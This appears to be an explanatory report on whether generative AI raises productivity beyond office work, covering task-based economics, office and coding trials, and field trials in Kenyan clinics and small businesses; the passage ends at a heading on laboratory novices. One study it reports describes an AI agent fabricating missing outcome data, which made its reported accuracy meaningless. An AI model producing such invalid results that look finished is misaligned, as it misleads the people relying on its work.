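# Does generative AI raise productivity only in office work? Evidence from hands-on jobs and robotics

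## What the question asks and how jobs divide into tasks

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. The generative AI people use at work is mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and tools built on them. Economists have measured how these tools affect productivity mainly in writing, programming, customer support and similar desk jobs. They know much less about the effects on people who fix cars, lay bricks or look after patients, so the benefits may appear limited to office work even if they are not.

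Office work, or knowledge work, means handling information at a desk for most of the day. In hands-on work, the core tasks are moving, making, repairing or handling physical things. In-person service requires the worker to be with the customer, patient or pupil. About 163 million people in the United States had a job in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* divides them into 22 occupation groups. Sorting those groups by their core tasks puts 65.2 million people (40.0%) in office work, 57.9 million (35.5%) in in-person service and 39.9 million (24.5%) in hands-on work.

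Sorting jobs into these groups takes some judgement. This report counts food preparation and serving workers (8.1 million people) and sales workers (14.2 million) as in-person service, though cooks work mostly with their hands and some salespeople rarely leave a desk. Moving all food workers to hands-on work and all salespeople to office work gives 48.7% office, 29.5% hands-on and 21.8% in-person. Either way, more than half of US workers have non-office jobs. The largest occupation in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers, is home health and personal care aides, with 4.3 million people. Retail salespersons and fast food workers follow with 3.9 million each.

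### Three different claims

The claim that generative AI helps only office workers can mean any of three things, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

The claim that generative AI raises productivity only in office work may be about occupations, meaning that accountants and programmers gain but plumbers and nurses do not. A single well-measured gain among plumbers would refute that. Records of workers in hands-on jobs using AI are a reason to doubt it but don't refute it. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, classified almost 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from April 2026. They found car technicians and industrial mechanics using the products to interpret test results, trace wiring faults and check machinery for wear, but they found no use in nearly a third of heavily physical occupations. Their data cannot show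 whether any of the mechanics saved time.

A narrower reading of the question is about tasks. Generative AI may speed up only the handling of information, in a garage as much as in a law firm. Hands-on workers would then gain less than office workers because they spend fewer hours on information. This is harder to test than it seems because better information can also shorten physical work. For example, a mechanic who identifies the failed part at the first attempt does not have to take the seat out twice.

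Finally, people may mean that generative AI cannot perform physical work without a robot. This is literally true of any software. The open question is how well robots work when AI models control them, and at what cost. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that progress in the fine motor skills that robots need had lagged well behind progress in generative AI. That lag has no bearing on whether a mechanic works faster when using generative AI on a phone.

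### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists study such questions by dividing jobs into tasks. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. An occupation is then a bundle of tasks. A new technology can take over some of them, speed up others and leave the rest unchanged.

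The approach became standard after *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) used it to explain why computers had raised the demand for educated workers. Autor and colleagues called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Driving through city traffic is routine for millions of people in the everyday sense, but they classed it as non-routine because nobody could write down the rules for doing it. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" to describe this difficulty.

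Tasks can be routine or non-routine, and cognitive or manual, which gives four categories. Autor and colleagues measured five because they split non-routine cognitive tasks into analysis and dealing with people. They called tasks that involve dealing with people "interactive", though the usual term now is "interpersonal". Iscenko and colleagues still sort work by whether it is routine and whether it is manual in 2026.

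| Category | Examples from Autor and colleagues | Effect they expected from computers | In a garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation | Substantial replacement of workers | Adding up an invoice |
| Non-routine cognitive | Medical diagnosis, legal writing | More productive workers | Working out why a power seat has failed |
| Interpersonal | Selling, managing others | More productive workers | Explaining the fault to the car's owner |
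| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Substantial replacement of workers | Spinning a wheel on a balancing machine |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks | Little effect either way | Freeing a corroded connector under the seat |

The scheme fitted the data of its time reasonably well. Between 1970 and 1998, the average US job fell 8.7 percentile points in routine cognitive content and 4.3 in routine manual content, while it rose 6.8 points in analysis and 11.5 in dealing with people. These percentiles are based on the distribution of jobs in 1960. Industries with 10 percentage points more routine work in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997, though the routine share explained only a tenth of the variation among the 140 industries.

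Generative AI can do some of the non-routine work that this scheme treated as hard to computerise. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005) listed writing a legal brief alongside a truck driver's left turn against traffic, since nobody could state the rules for either. Language models now draft legal briefs without stated rules, because they learn patterns from examples. Autor and colleagues mentioned pattern-recognising software in a footnote, but said it had so far played little part. A chatbot still cannot make the left turn, but missing rules are no longer the only obstacle, because the turn also needs a vehicle, sensors and a controller that reacts in time. So for a tool that produces text, the line between cognitive and manual work matters more than the line between routine and non-routine work.

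Skill level is a poor guide to which tasks can be automated. *Upstairs Downstairs*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston article about computerisation in a bank, listed mopping a floor and removing staples from checks as tasks that almost anyone can do but that programmers had largely failed to automate. Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox.

### A mechanic's day

Car repair combines information work with physical work. O*NET OnLine's *Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics*, a page of the US government's occupational database, lists 30 tasks. Only four consist entirely of talking or handling information: reviewing work orders, estimating costs, conferring with customers, and planning the work from charts and manuals. Most of the others require hands-on work on the vehicle, and 96% of the workers surveyed said they used their hands continually or almost continually. Yet the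 page lists "getting information" first among the job's general activities, ahead of repairing mechanical equipment. The number of tasks of each kind does not measure how much time mechanics spend on them.

Levy and Murnane describe the repair of a new Ford Taurus whose power seat does not move. The technician connects a computerised diagnostic tool, which tests for the problems that engineers foresaw: a faulty switch, a broken wire, a dead motor. But the electronic components in a new car can interact in ways that no engineer foresaw, and then the tool finds no error. The technician has to solve the problem another way, perhaps by recalling a similar case.

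Unlike the diagnostic tool, a chatbot lets the technician describe the symptoms in ordinary words and, if the model is multimodal (able to handle images, sound or video as well as text), add a photograph of the connector. It can suggest likely causes and a test for each, but it may be wrong, and it cannot hold a probe against the wire to check. Diagnosis in a garage involves both reasoning and physical work, and the chatbot can help only with the reasoning.

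Looking up the wiring diagram or the removal procedure is closer to pure information work. Mechanics already search online manual databases for this, so the chatbot helps only if it improves on that search, which depends on it having access to the right manual. Without the manual, it may produce a plausible but wrong figure. Paperwork most resembles office work, and a chatbot can draft all of it, including the estimate, the work order and the note telling the owner what went wrong. For the repair itself, someone has to unbolt the seat, replace a length of wire and put everything back, and the chatbot can only offer instructions.

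A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Further training steers it towards useful answers. The model can respond to an unforeseen fault because it doesn't need someone to write a rule for each question.

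A conventional industrial robot is nearly the reverse. Engineers store a sequence of movements, and the arm repeats it precisely. Autor and colleagues trace this principle back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. Such a robot can move a windshield into place on an assembly line because the factory brings every windshield to the same spot. Autor and colleagues credit the economist Herbert Simon with the general point that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Repair garages have little of that control because the cars that come in differ in model, age and rust.

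### Time saved, output per hour and profit

Productivity is output per unit of input. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The National Academies use both measures, usually with gross domestic product as the output, but the two can diverge even within a single garage.

Suppose a mechanic works eight paid hours a day and each job takes two hours: 30 minutes of diagnosis, 15 of looking things up, 15 of paperwork and 60 of repair. A chatbot cuts the first three tasks from 60 minutes in total to 36. Each job then takes 96 minutes, which is 20% less, so the mechanic can finish five a day instead of four, or 25% more per hour. In general, if AI can speed up a share *s* of working time and cuts that part by a fraction *c*, output per hour can rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s* × *c*). In this example, *s* is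 0.5 and *c* is 0.4, so the factor is 1.25. Even if the chatbot eliminated all the time spent on the first three tasks, output could only double, because the hour of repair would remain (unless better diagnosis shortened that too).

Whether output rises depends on factors other than the chatbot. Suppose the garage charges $150 a job, pays the mechanic $30 an hour, and spends $200 a day on the building and tools. The chatbot costs $10 a day, counted as capital in the calculations below.

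| Situation | Jobs per day | Jobs per paid hour | Jobs per $100 of labour and capital | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | $160 |
| Chatbot, customers waiting | 5 | 0.63 | 1.11 | $300 |
| Chatbot, no extra customers | 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 | $150 |
| Chatbot, customers waiting, price per job falls 20% | 5 | 0.63 | 1.11 | $150 |
| New machine at $110 a day, no chatbot, customers waiting | 5 | 0.63 | 0.91 | $200 |

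If the garage gets no extra customers, the mechanic still saves 96 minutes a day and would truthfully report this in a survey, but labour productivity does not change and profit falls by the price of the chatbot. Output per hour would then rise only if the garage cut paid hours. If the garage bills by the hour, or its competitors buy the same chatbot, the price of a job drops and customers get the gain.

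The machine in the last row raises labour productivity by 25%, as the chatbot does when customers are waiting. It doesn't raise total factor productivity, because the garage used extra capital to do the extra job. An expensive robot can likewise raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Exposure ratings estimate how far AI could speed up or perform an occupation's tasks. They cover nearly every job, but they are forecasts, and *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ratings leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether anyone adopts the tool. Experiments measure an effect directly. Researchers give the tool to randomly chosen workers and compare them with the rest, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the tool caused it.

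In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, productivity rose by about 20–60% in controlled trials and by 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower still in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange, such as an employer's staggered introduction of a tool. Over 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. The larger gains therefore probably wouldn't hold across a whole working week, even in an office.

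Usage records show what people ask for, at a scale no experiment can match, but not what happens after the conversation ends. Surveys reach occupations where nobody has run an experiment, but they depend on workers' own estimates of the time they saved. Such estimates may reveal little about output, as the example of the garage with no extra customers shows.

Robots require different measures. Laboratory tests usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task as the testers defined it. Workplace records can add throughput, the units of work completed per hour, and the autonomy rate, the share of operating time in which the robot works without human intervention. A robot that folds nine out of ten shirts has a success rate of 90%, but a laundry also needs to know how long each shirt takes, what the robot costs per hour, and who handles the shirts it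 fails to fold.

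## Experiments in office work and customer support

Most of the trials behind generative AI's reputation for raising productivity used tools that few people would choose now, the oldest of which predates ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (*Generative AI at Work*, 2025) studied a software company that introduced an AI assistant to its customer-support agents in stages, comparing agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Noy and Zhang (*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, 2023) paid professionals to write short work documents such as press releases, and gave a random half of them ChatGPT. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*) pooled three field experiments with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as the developer typed. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (*Navigating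 the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026) set realistic tasks for Boston Consulting Group staff.

Two larger trials followed people through their ordinary work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tracked office workers whose employers randomly allocated licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into software for email, documents and video meetings. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the online retailer Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen after-sales agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution in each chat. The experiment ran in January and February 2024, though the paper dates from November 2026.

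| Study | Workers | Tool | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents at one company | Assistant built on an early GPT model | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | ChatGPT, 2023 | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more completed code changes |
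| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4, 2023 | 12% more tasks done, 25% faster; fewer correct answers on a task that did not suit the model |
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 office workers in 66 firms | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, no change in meetings |
| Ni and colleagues | 5,940 new support agents | Assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models, 2024 | Chats 1.1% shorter, ratings 0.04 points higher out of 5 |

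The largest effect comes from the most artificial setting, in which Noy and Zhang's participants each wrote short pieces for strangers to grade, with bonuses for quality. Alibaba's agents served their usual customers and mostly ignored the assistant, which was optional. However, the tools and outcomes differ too much for a strict comparison.

The consultants' results depended heavily on the task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 385 consultants 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, and gave the other 373 a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Among consultants who worked on that problem without AI, 84% got it right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to prompting. Graders still rated the AI-assisted answers as more coherent. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might solve the same problem easily,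 but the difficulty the consultants had in telling where the tool would fail remains. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 128 office staff at an industrial company. Those with generative AI worked faster on every task and did better at summarising and creating material, but the quality of their work fell when they had to gather knowledge.

### Newer models and coding agents

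The best-known negative result comes from METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of the time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a running review of the evidence, reports that the developers had expected to be 24% faster with AI and afterwards still believed they had been 20% faster.

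METR began a second round in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates a probable lower bound on the speed-up because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work. Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some of this selection also affected the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes submitting neat, well-defined tasks and keeping back large,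 open-ended ones. The slowdown of early 2025 has probably become a speed-up of unknown size.

By then many developers had moved from code completion to agents, which take a goal, read the relevant files, write and run code, and correct their own errors over many steps. As late as May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) described every productivity study in its literature survey as a study of completion or chat tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) supplied some of the missing evidence on agents from Microsoft, where engineers took up Claude Code and Copilot CLI in large numbers from January 2026. Over the next four months, early adopters merged 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) than predicted from the output of engineers who used neither agent. The interval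 was 14% to 34%, and the gain did not clearly fade.

The agents' 24% gain is close to the 26% that Cui and colleagues measured for code completion, but it comes on top of any gain from the older Copilot, which Microsoft's engineers already had. The evidence is weaker than a trial's because engineers chose whether to adopt the agents. Teams can also merge more pull requests without producing more, by splitting their work into smaller ones. A check with a false start date in October 2025 found no effect, as it should. Microsoft has a financial interest in the result because it owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

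Outside programming, the most careful recent trial involves patent lawyers. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, gave randomly chosen lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part, and that independent attorneys who did not know which drafts involved AI scored the AI-assisted ones 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and 0.38 higher after 90. The 90-day gain would lift an average draft above roughly 65% of those written without the tool. Google, which employs most of the researchers, supplied the tool and funded the trial.

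None of these researchers tested the models on sale in December 2026, so if a trial found that AI failed at an office task, that finding may no longer hold.

### Who gains most

In the early trials, weaker workers usually gained most. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the least skilled agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled worked no faster and did slightly worse on quality. Among the consultants, the lower half improved by 43% and the upper half by 17%, according to Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Cruces and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer model, GPT-4.1, when they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer a boss's email by working out what had gone wrong in a business. The better-educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher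 than the rest without AI and 0.14 higher with it.

The usual explanation is that the tool passes on what better workers do. The software company had records of years of conversations, their outcomes, and which agents performed best. A model trained on those records learns which questions and fixes tend to resolve an issue, and suggests them to every agent. New agents get advice in their first week that others took months to work out, while top agents mostly see suggestions for what they already do. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. ChatGPT had no such records when Noy and Zhang tested it on press releases, but it had learned from a lot of competent writing, which probably helped weak writers in much the same way.

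Ni and colleagues divided Alibaba's agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth but lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth. It also made the top agents' customers slightly more likely to come back with the same problem. Alibaba's agents handle two or three chats at once, and the researchers suspect that top agents who used the assistant switched to other chats more, leaving customers waiting. Their time away from a chat rose by 27%, though the statistical evidence for that is weak.

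Swings this large are hard to believe. Some agents land in the bottom fifth through bad luck, and their ratings should recover with or without an assistant. Yet the ratings of bottom-fifth agents with the assistant rose by 0.80 points in total, so an effect of 0.81 would mean that their ratings would not have recovered at all without it. The true effects may well be smaller, even if their direction matches what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

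Experience seems to matter more when the output needs judgement. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent made up that information from the same variables it then used for prediction, so its reported accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether AI helped anyone. It does suggest why a novice can more safely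 use AI for customer support replies that are sent with one click than for an analysis that looks finished.

Workers who produce better results with AI have not necessarily learned to produce them without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that when the patent lawyers reviewed a draft without AI after 90 days, the seniors who had used the tool did better than those who hadn't, while the juniors showed no average gain. The junior result comes from 24 people, only seven of them in the comparison group, according to a Korean summary of the trial by PyTorchKR (2026). In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had 573 consultants attempt data-science tasks outside their skills. ChatGPT raised their scores, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it. The less-educated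 Argentines, however, kept a small part of their gain.

### From a faster task to a more productive job

In the Alibaba trial, a large gain on one step produced only a small gain overall. Agents who used the assistant identified the customer's problem 27.6% faster. That step takes about 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat, so the saving is 10 seconds, or 2.1% of the chat. Chats became 4.1% shorter because agents also replied faster later on. But on an average day agents used the assistant in only 29% of their chats, so the average saving for everyone with access was 1.1%, or about five seconds per chat. That saving may not increase output, since an agent with several chats open was probably busy with another customer for part of the time.

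For office workers too, the gain is smaller when measured over the whole week. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, participants had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email, and regular use of Copilot cut this by 3.6 hours, or 31%. That is 9% of a 40-hour week, and output per hour would rise by about 10% if people used the saved time as productively as the rest. Across everyone with a licence, including those who rarely opened Copilot, the saving was 1.3 hours, or about 3% of the week. The researchers could not observe output, so they do not know what people did with the saved time.

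Meetings did not get shorter, although workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. One person can answer an email faster but cannot end a meeting early for everybody. Later data from Microsoft's software show a similar imbalance. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) found that heavy users of AI performed 21% more actions in programs for producing documents and similar files and 7% more in programs for communication, although the number of actions does not measure output.

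Faster work with AI can also create more work for other people, such as those who review the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records of 22,000 developers up to May 2026 in which individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than the gains. Some of the extra work falls on the users of AI. When *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked engineers what had cost them time with coding agents, 49% of the 67 who gave a substantive answer described wrong or poor output, and 18% mentioned having to check it.

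Employers can recover some of the loss by changing the job to suit the tool. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Without such changes, effects on a whole job can be hard to detect. Imas describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where AI should be useful. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out an effect of more than 2% on earnings or hours. Output may have changed more, since it can rise while pay and hours stay the same.

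The trials may miss some of the gain, because an experiment with fixed tasks measures how fast people do work they would have done anyway. Asked for the main value of coding agents, 30% of the engineers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* named work in unfamiliar code or technologies, and 24% described exploring or attempting a wider range of tasks. If someone completes a useful job they would otherwise have left undone, there is no completion time without AI to compare it with.

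### What a building site, kitchen or ward lacks

Researchers had practical reasons to start with writers, programmers and support agents. The inputs and outputs of their work are text, so a language model can be used in nearly all of it. Computers also log the results, which is how Alibaba could supply timestamps, transcripts and ratings from 2.56 million chats. Most errors in these jobs are easy to fix, because a customer can write again and a developer can undo a change. Errors in other office work can be harder to fix, such as a flaw in a patent that surfaces years later, when a competitor challenges it in court.

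| | Text in and text out | Logged results | Errors cheap to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chat | Nearly everything | Every message, plus some customer ratings | Usually |
| Building site | Plans and permits, but not the wall | Deliveries and inspections, seldom one worker's output | Seldom, since someone may have to tear out finished work |
| Restaurant kitchen | Orders and recipes, but not the food | Orders and perhaps serving times, seldom one cook's work | Often, though not if a guest has an allergy |
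| Hospital ward | Notes and handovers, but not the care | Extensive records, but many people affect each patient | Often not, since a wrong dose can do lasting harm |

Of the three settings, a building site is the least favorable for generative AI in every respect. A hospital ward has plenty of text and records, so it differs from an office mainly in how much harm a mistake can do. Mistakes do less harm in a kitchen than in either of the other two, but cooks spend little of their time on anything a chatbot could produce.

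These gaps have different consequences. Poor records make a gain harder to measure, but no smaller, so the lack of trials on building sites is weak evidence that builders gain nothing. Physical output limits the gain itself, as the hour of repair does for the mechanic. Where errors are serious, checking for them also reduces the gain. If a suggestion saves a nurse five minutes but a colleague needs six to check it, the ward loses a minute each time, even if the suggestions are usually good.

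The explanation for why novices gain most also depends on the workplace, because an AI tool can pass on the practice of better workers only if somebody has recorded it. Transcripts capture almost everything support agents do, but a language model can learn very little about bricklaying from a finished wall. Car repair falls in between, since manuals and service records contain much of what an experienced mechanic knows about faults, but little about how to free a corroded bolt without snapping it. On this reasoning, an apprentice mechanic should gain most in diagnosis and least in handling tools.

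Even the desk staff of hands-on industries have been slower to use AI. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, participants at construction and manufacturing firms used Copilot in 27% of weeks, against 48% in telecommunications. All of them used Microsoft's office programs heavily, so the physical nature of building work cannot fully explain the gap. Use varied more between employers than between industries, from an average of 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, perhaps because some trained their staff and others did not.

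## Experiments in hands-on and in-person work

Randomised trials of generative AI are much rarer outside the office. As of June 2026, a trial in Kenyan clinics was still one of the first anywhere to test whether the technology affects patient outcomes, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Trials of repair technicians or factory operators are hard to find, and most of the evidence on these workers comes from interviews, prototypes and companies' own success stories.

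Four randomised studies cover clinics, small businesses and a laboratory. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) then tested nearly the same tool to see whether patients did better. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) gave owners of small Kenyan businesses an AI adviser. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners in a real laboratory access to language models.

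| Study | People | AI help | Part of the job | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 106 clinicians, nearly 40,000 visits | GPT-4o checks notes during the visit | Examination, diagnosis, treatment plan | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients | As above | As above | No significant difference in treatment failure |
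| Otis and colleagues | 640 business owners | GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp | Planning | No significant average change in revenue and profit |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Learning and carrying out laboratory work | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |

Three of the four experiments took place in Kenya, two of them at the same clinics, so the results may not carry over to countries where expert advice is easier to get.

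### A second opinion in the clinic

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship and treats conditions from fevers to high blood pressure. The tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic patient record. Each time an officer finishes a part of the record, such as symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o with a summary of Kenyan guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Officers can ignore a yellow warning but have to acknowledge a red one before they continue, and they make every decision themselves.

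In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In absolute terms, the reductions in the table mean that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell most, by 32%.

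AI Consult cannot perform the physical examination, which is the hands-on part of a visit, but it shows a red warning if the notes lack vital signs such as temperature or pulse, so the officer goes back to measure them. Michigan Public (2026) reported a case in which a clinical officer examining an infant heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, a sign of a heart defect. She credited AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A single case proves little, but it illustrates how a program that reads only text can improve a physical examination.

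Care may have improved less than the ratings did. The doctors saw only the notes, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer ones, about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490 for officers without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

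Visits also took longer with the tool. The median was 16.4 minutes for officers with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes for the others. At that rate, avoiding one diagnostic error takes about an hour of an officer's time, though the same hour also avoids one or two treatment errors. Labour productivity fell when measured as patients seen per hour. If output also includes quality, whether productivity fell depends on how much an avoided error is worth.

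Officers seem to have learned from the warnings. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which its first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%. The share stayed at 45–50% among the rest, whose notes the software checked without showing them the result. The officers with the tool may have learned to treat patients better, or merely to write notes that avoid a red response. Korom and colleagues did not test them without the tool afterwards.

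### Better notes, similar recoveries

Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues followed patients for 14 days and had experts decide whether treatment had failed. It failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the interval runs from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without.

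Reviewers again preferred the notes of officers with AI Consult. The odds of a note containing an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of it containing an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the researchers found no improvement in several practices they could check more directly, including the use of antibiotics for fever, malaria prescriptions and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved too few patients to rule out an improvement.

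Bad advice does not seem to explain the lack of effect on recovery. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings considered 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. But officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

The outcome left little room for improvement because treatment failed for only 20 patients in 1,000. In the earlier study, doctors found treatment errors in about half the visits, but only about 4% of patients said a week later that they were not feeling better. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or an infection probably recover even if the prescription is wrong. Benefits such as catching a heart defect or using fewer unnecessary antibiotics might take years to show up in patients' health.

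The tool added much less time in the trial. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, though consultations were slightly longer overall with the tool. Running the model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. That saving doesn't account for what Penda pays for software, training and support.

Penda had to do more than install the software to get officers to use the advice. In an earlier version, officers had to ask for help, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version responded automatically, but in its first weeks officers who could see the red warnings left nearly as many unresolved as those who could not. Penda then sped up the responses, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20% for officers who could see the warnings, compared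 with 40% for those who could not.

Timing was particularly difficult because the patient was in the room. Penda had first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. Clinicians often commit to a decision by telling the patient, whereas a developer can revise a draft before anyone else sees it.

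### Advice that someone has to carry out

The businesses that Otis and colleagues studied included fast-food restaurants, poultry farms and shops selling printing and computer access. Their owners did physical work or served customers, but the AI adviser helped them run the business. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. One restaurant owner asked about changing the menu, a milk seller asked about adding products, and others asked how to hatch and raise healthy chickens. Owners without the adviser received a standard business guide. Both groups reported their revenue and profits over the next two months.

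On average, the adviser raised business performance by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. This interval excludes gains as large as those in some office trials, but not a modest benefit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, whose interval includes zero.

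This is the reverse of the pattern in customer support, where the least skilled agents gained most. In their 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the difference to which suggestions the owners acted on, since their questions and the answers they received were similar.

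A support agent can send a good suggestion as it stands, but a business owner has to choose among several, find the money and carry one out. The adviser made ideas easy to get but did not supply the judgement to choose among them. Suppose it suggests that a poultry farmer clean the water containers more often and consider a second flock. Both ideas may be sensible in general, but a farmer whose birds are already sick should start with the water, and an experienced farmer is more likely to see that.

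The median owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been in business for one year. Older tradespeople might choose differently. Two months is also a short time for an investment to pay off, so an owner who spends money on a good idea could look worse at first.

### Beginners in a laboratory

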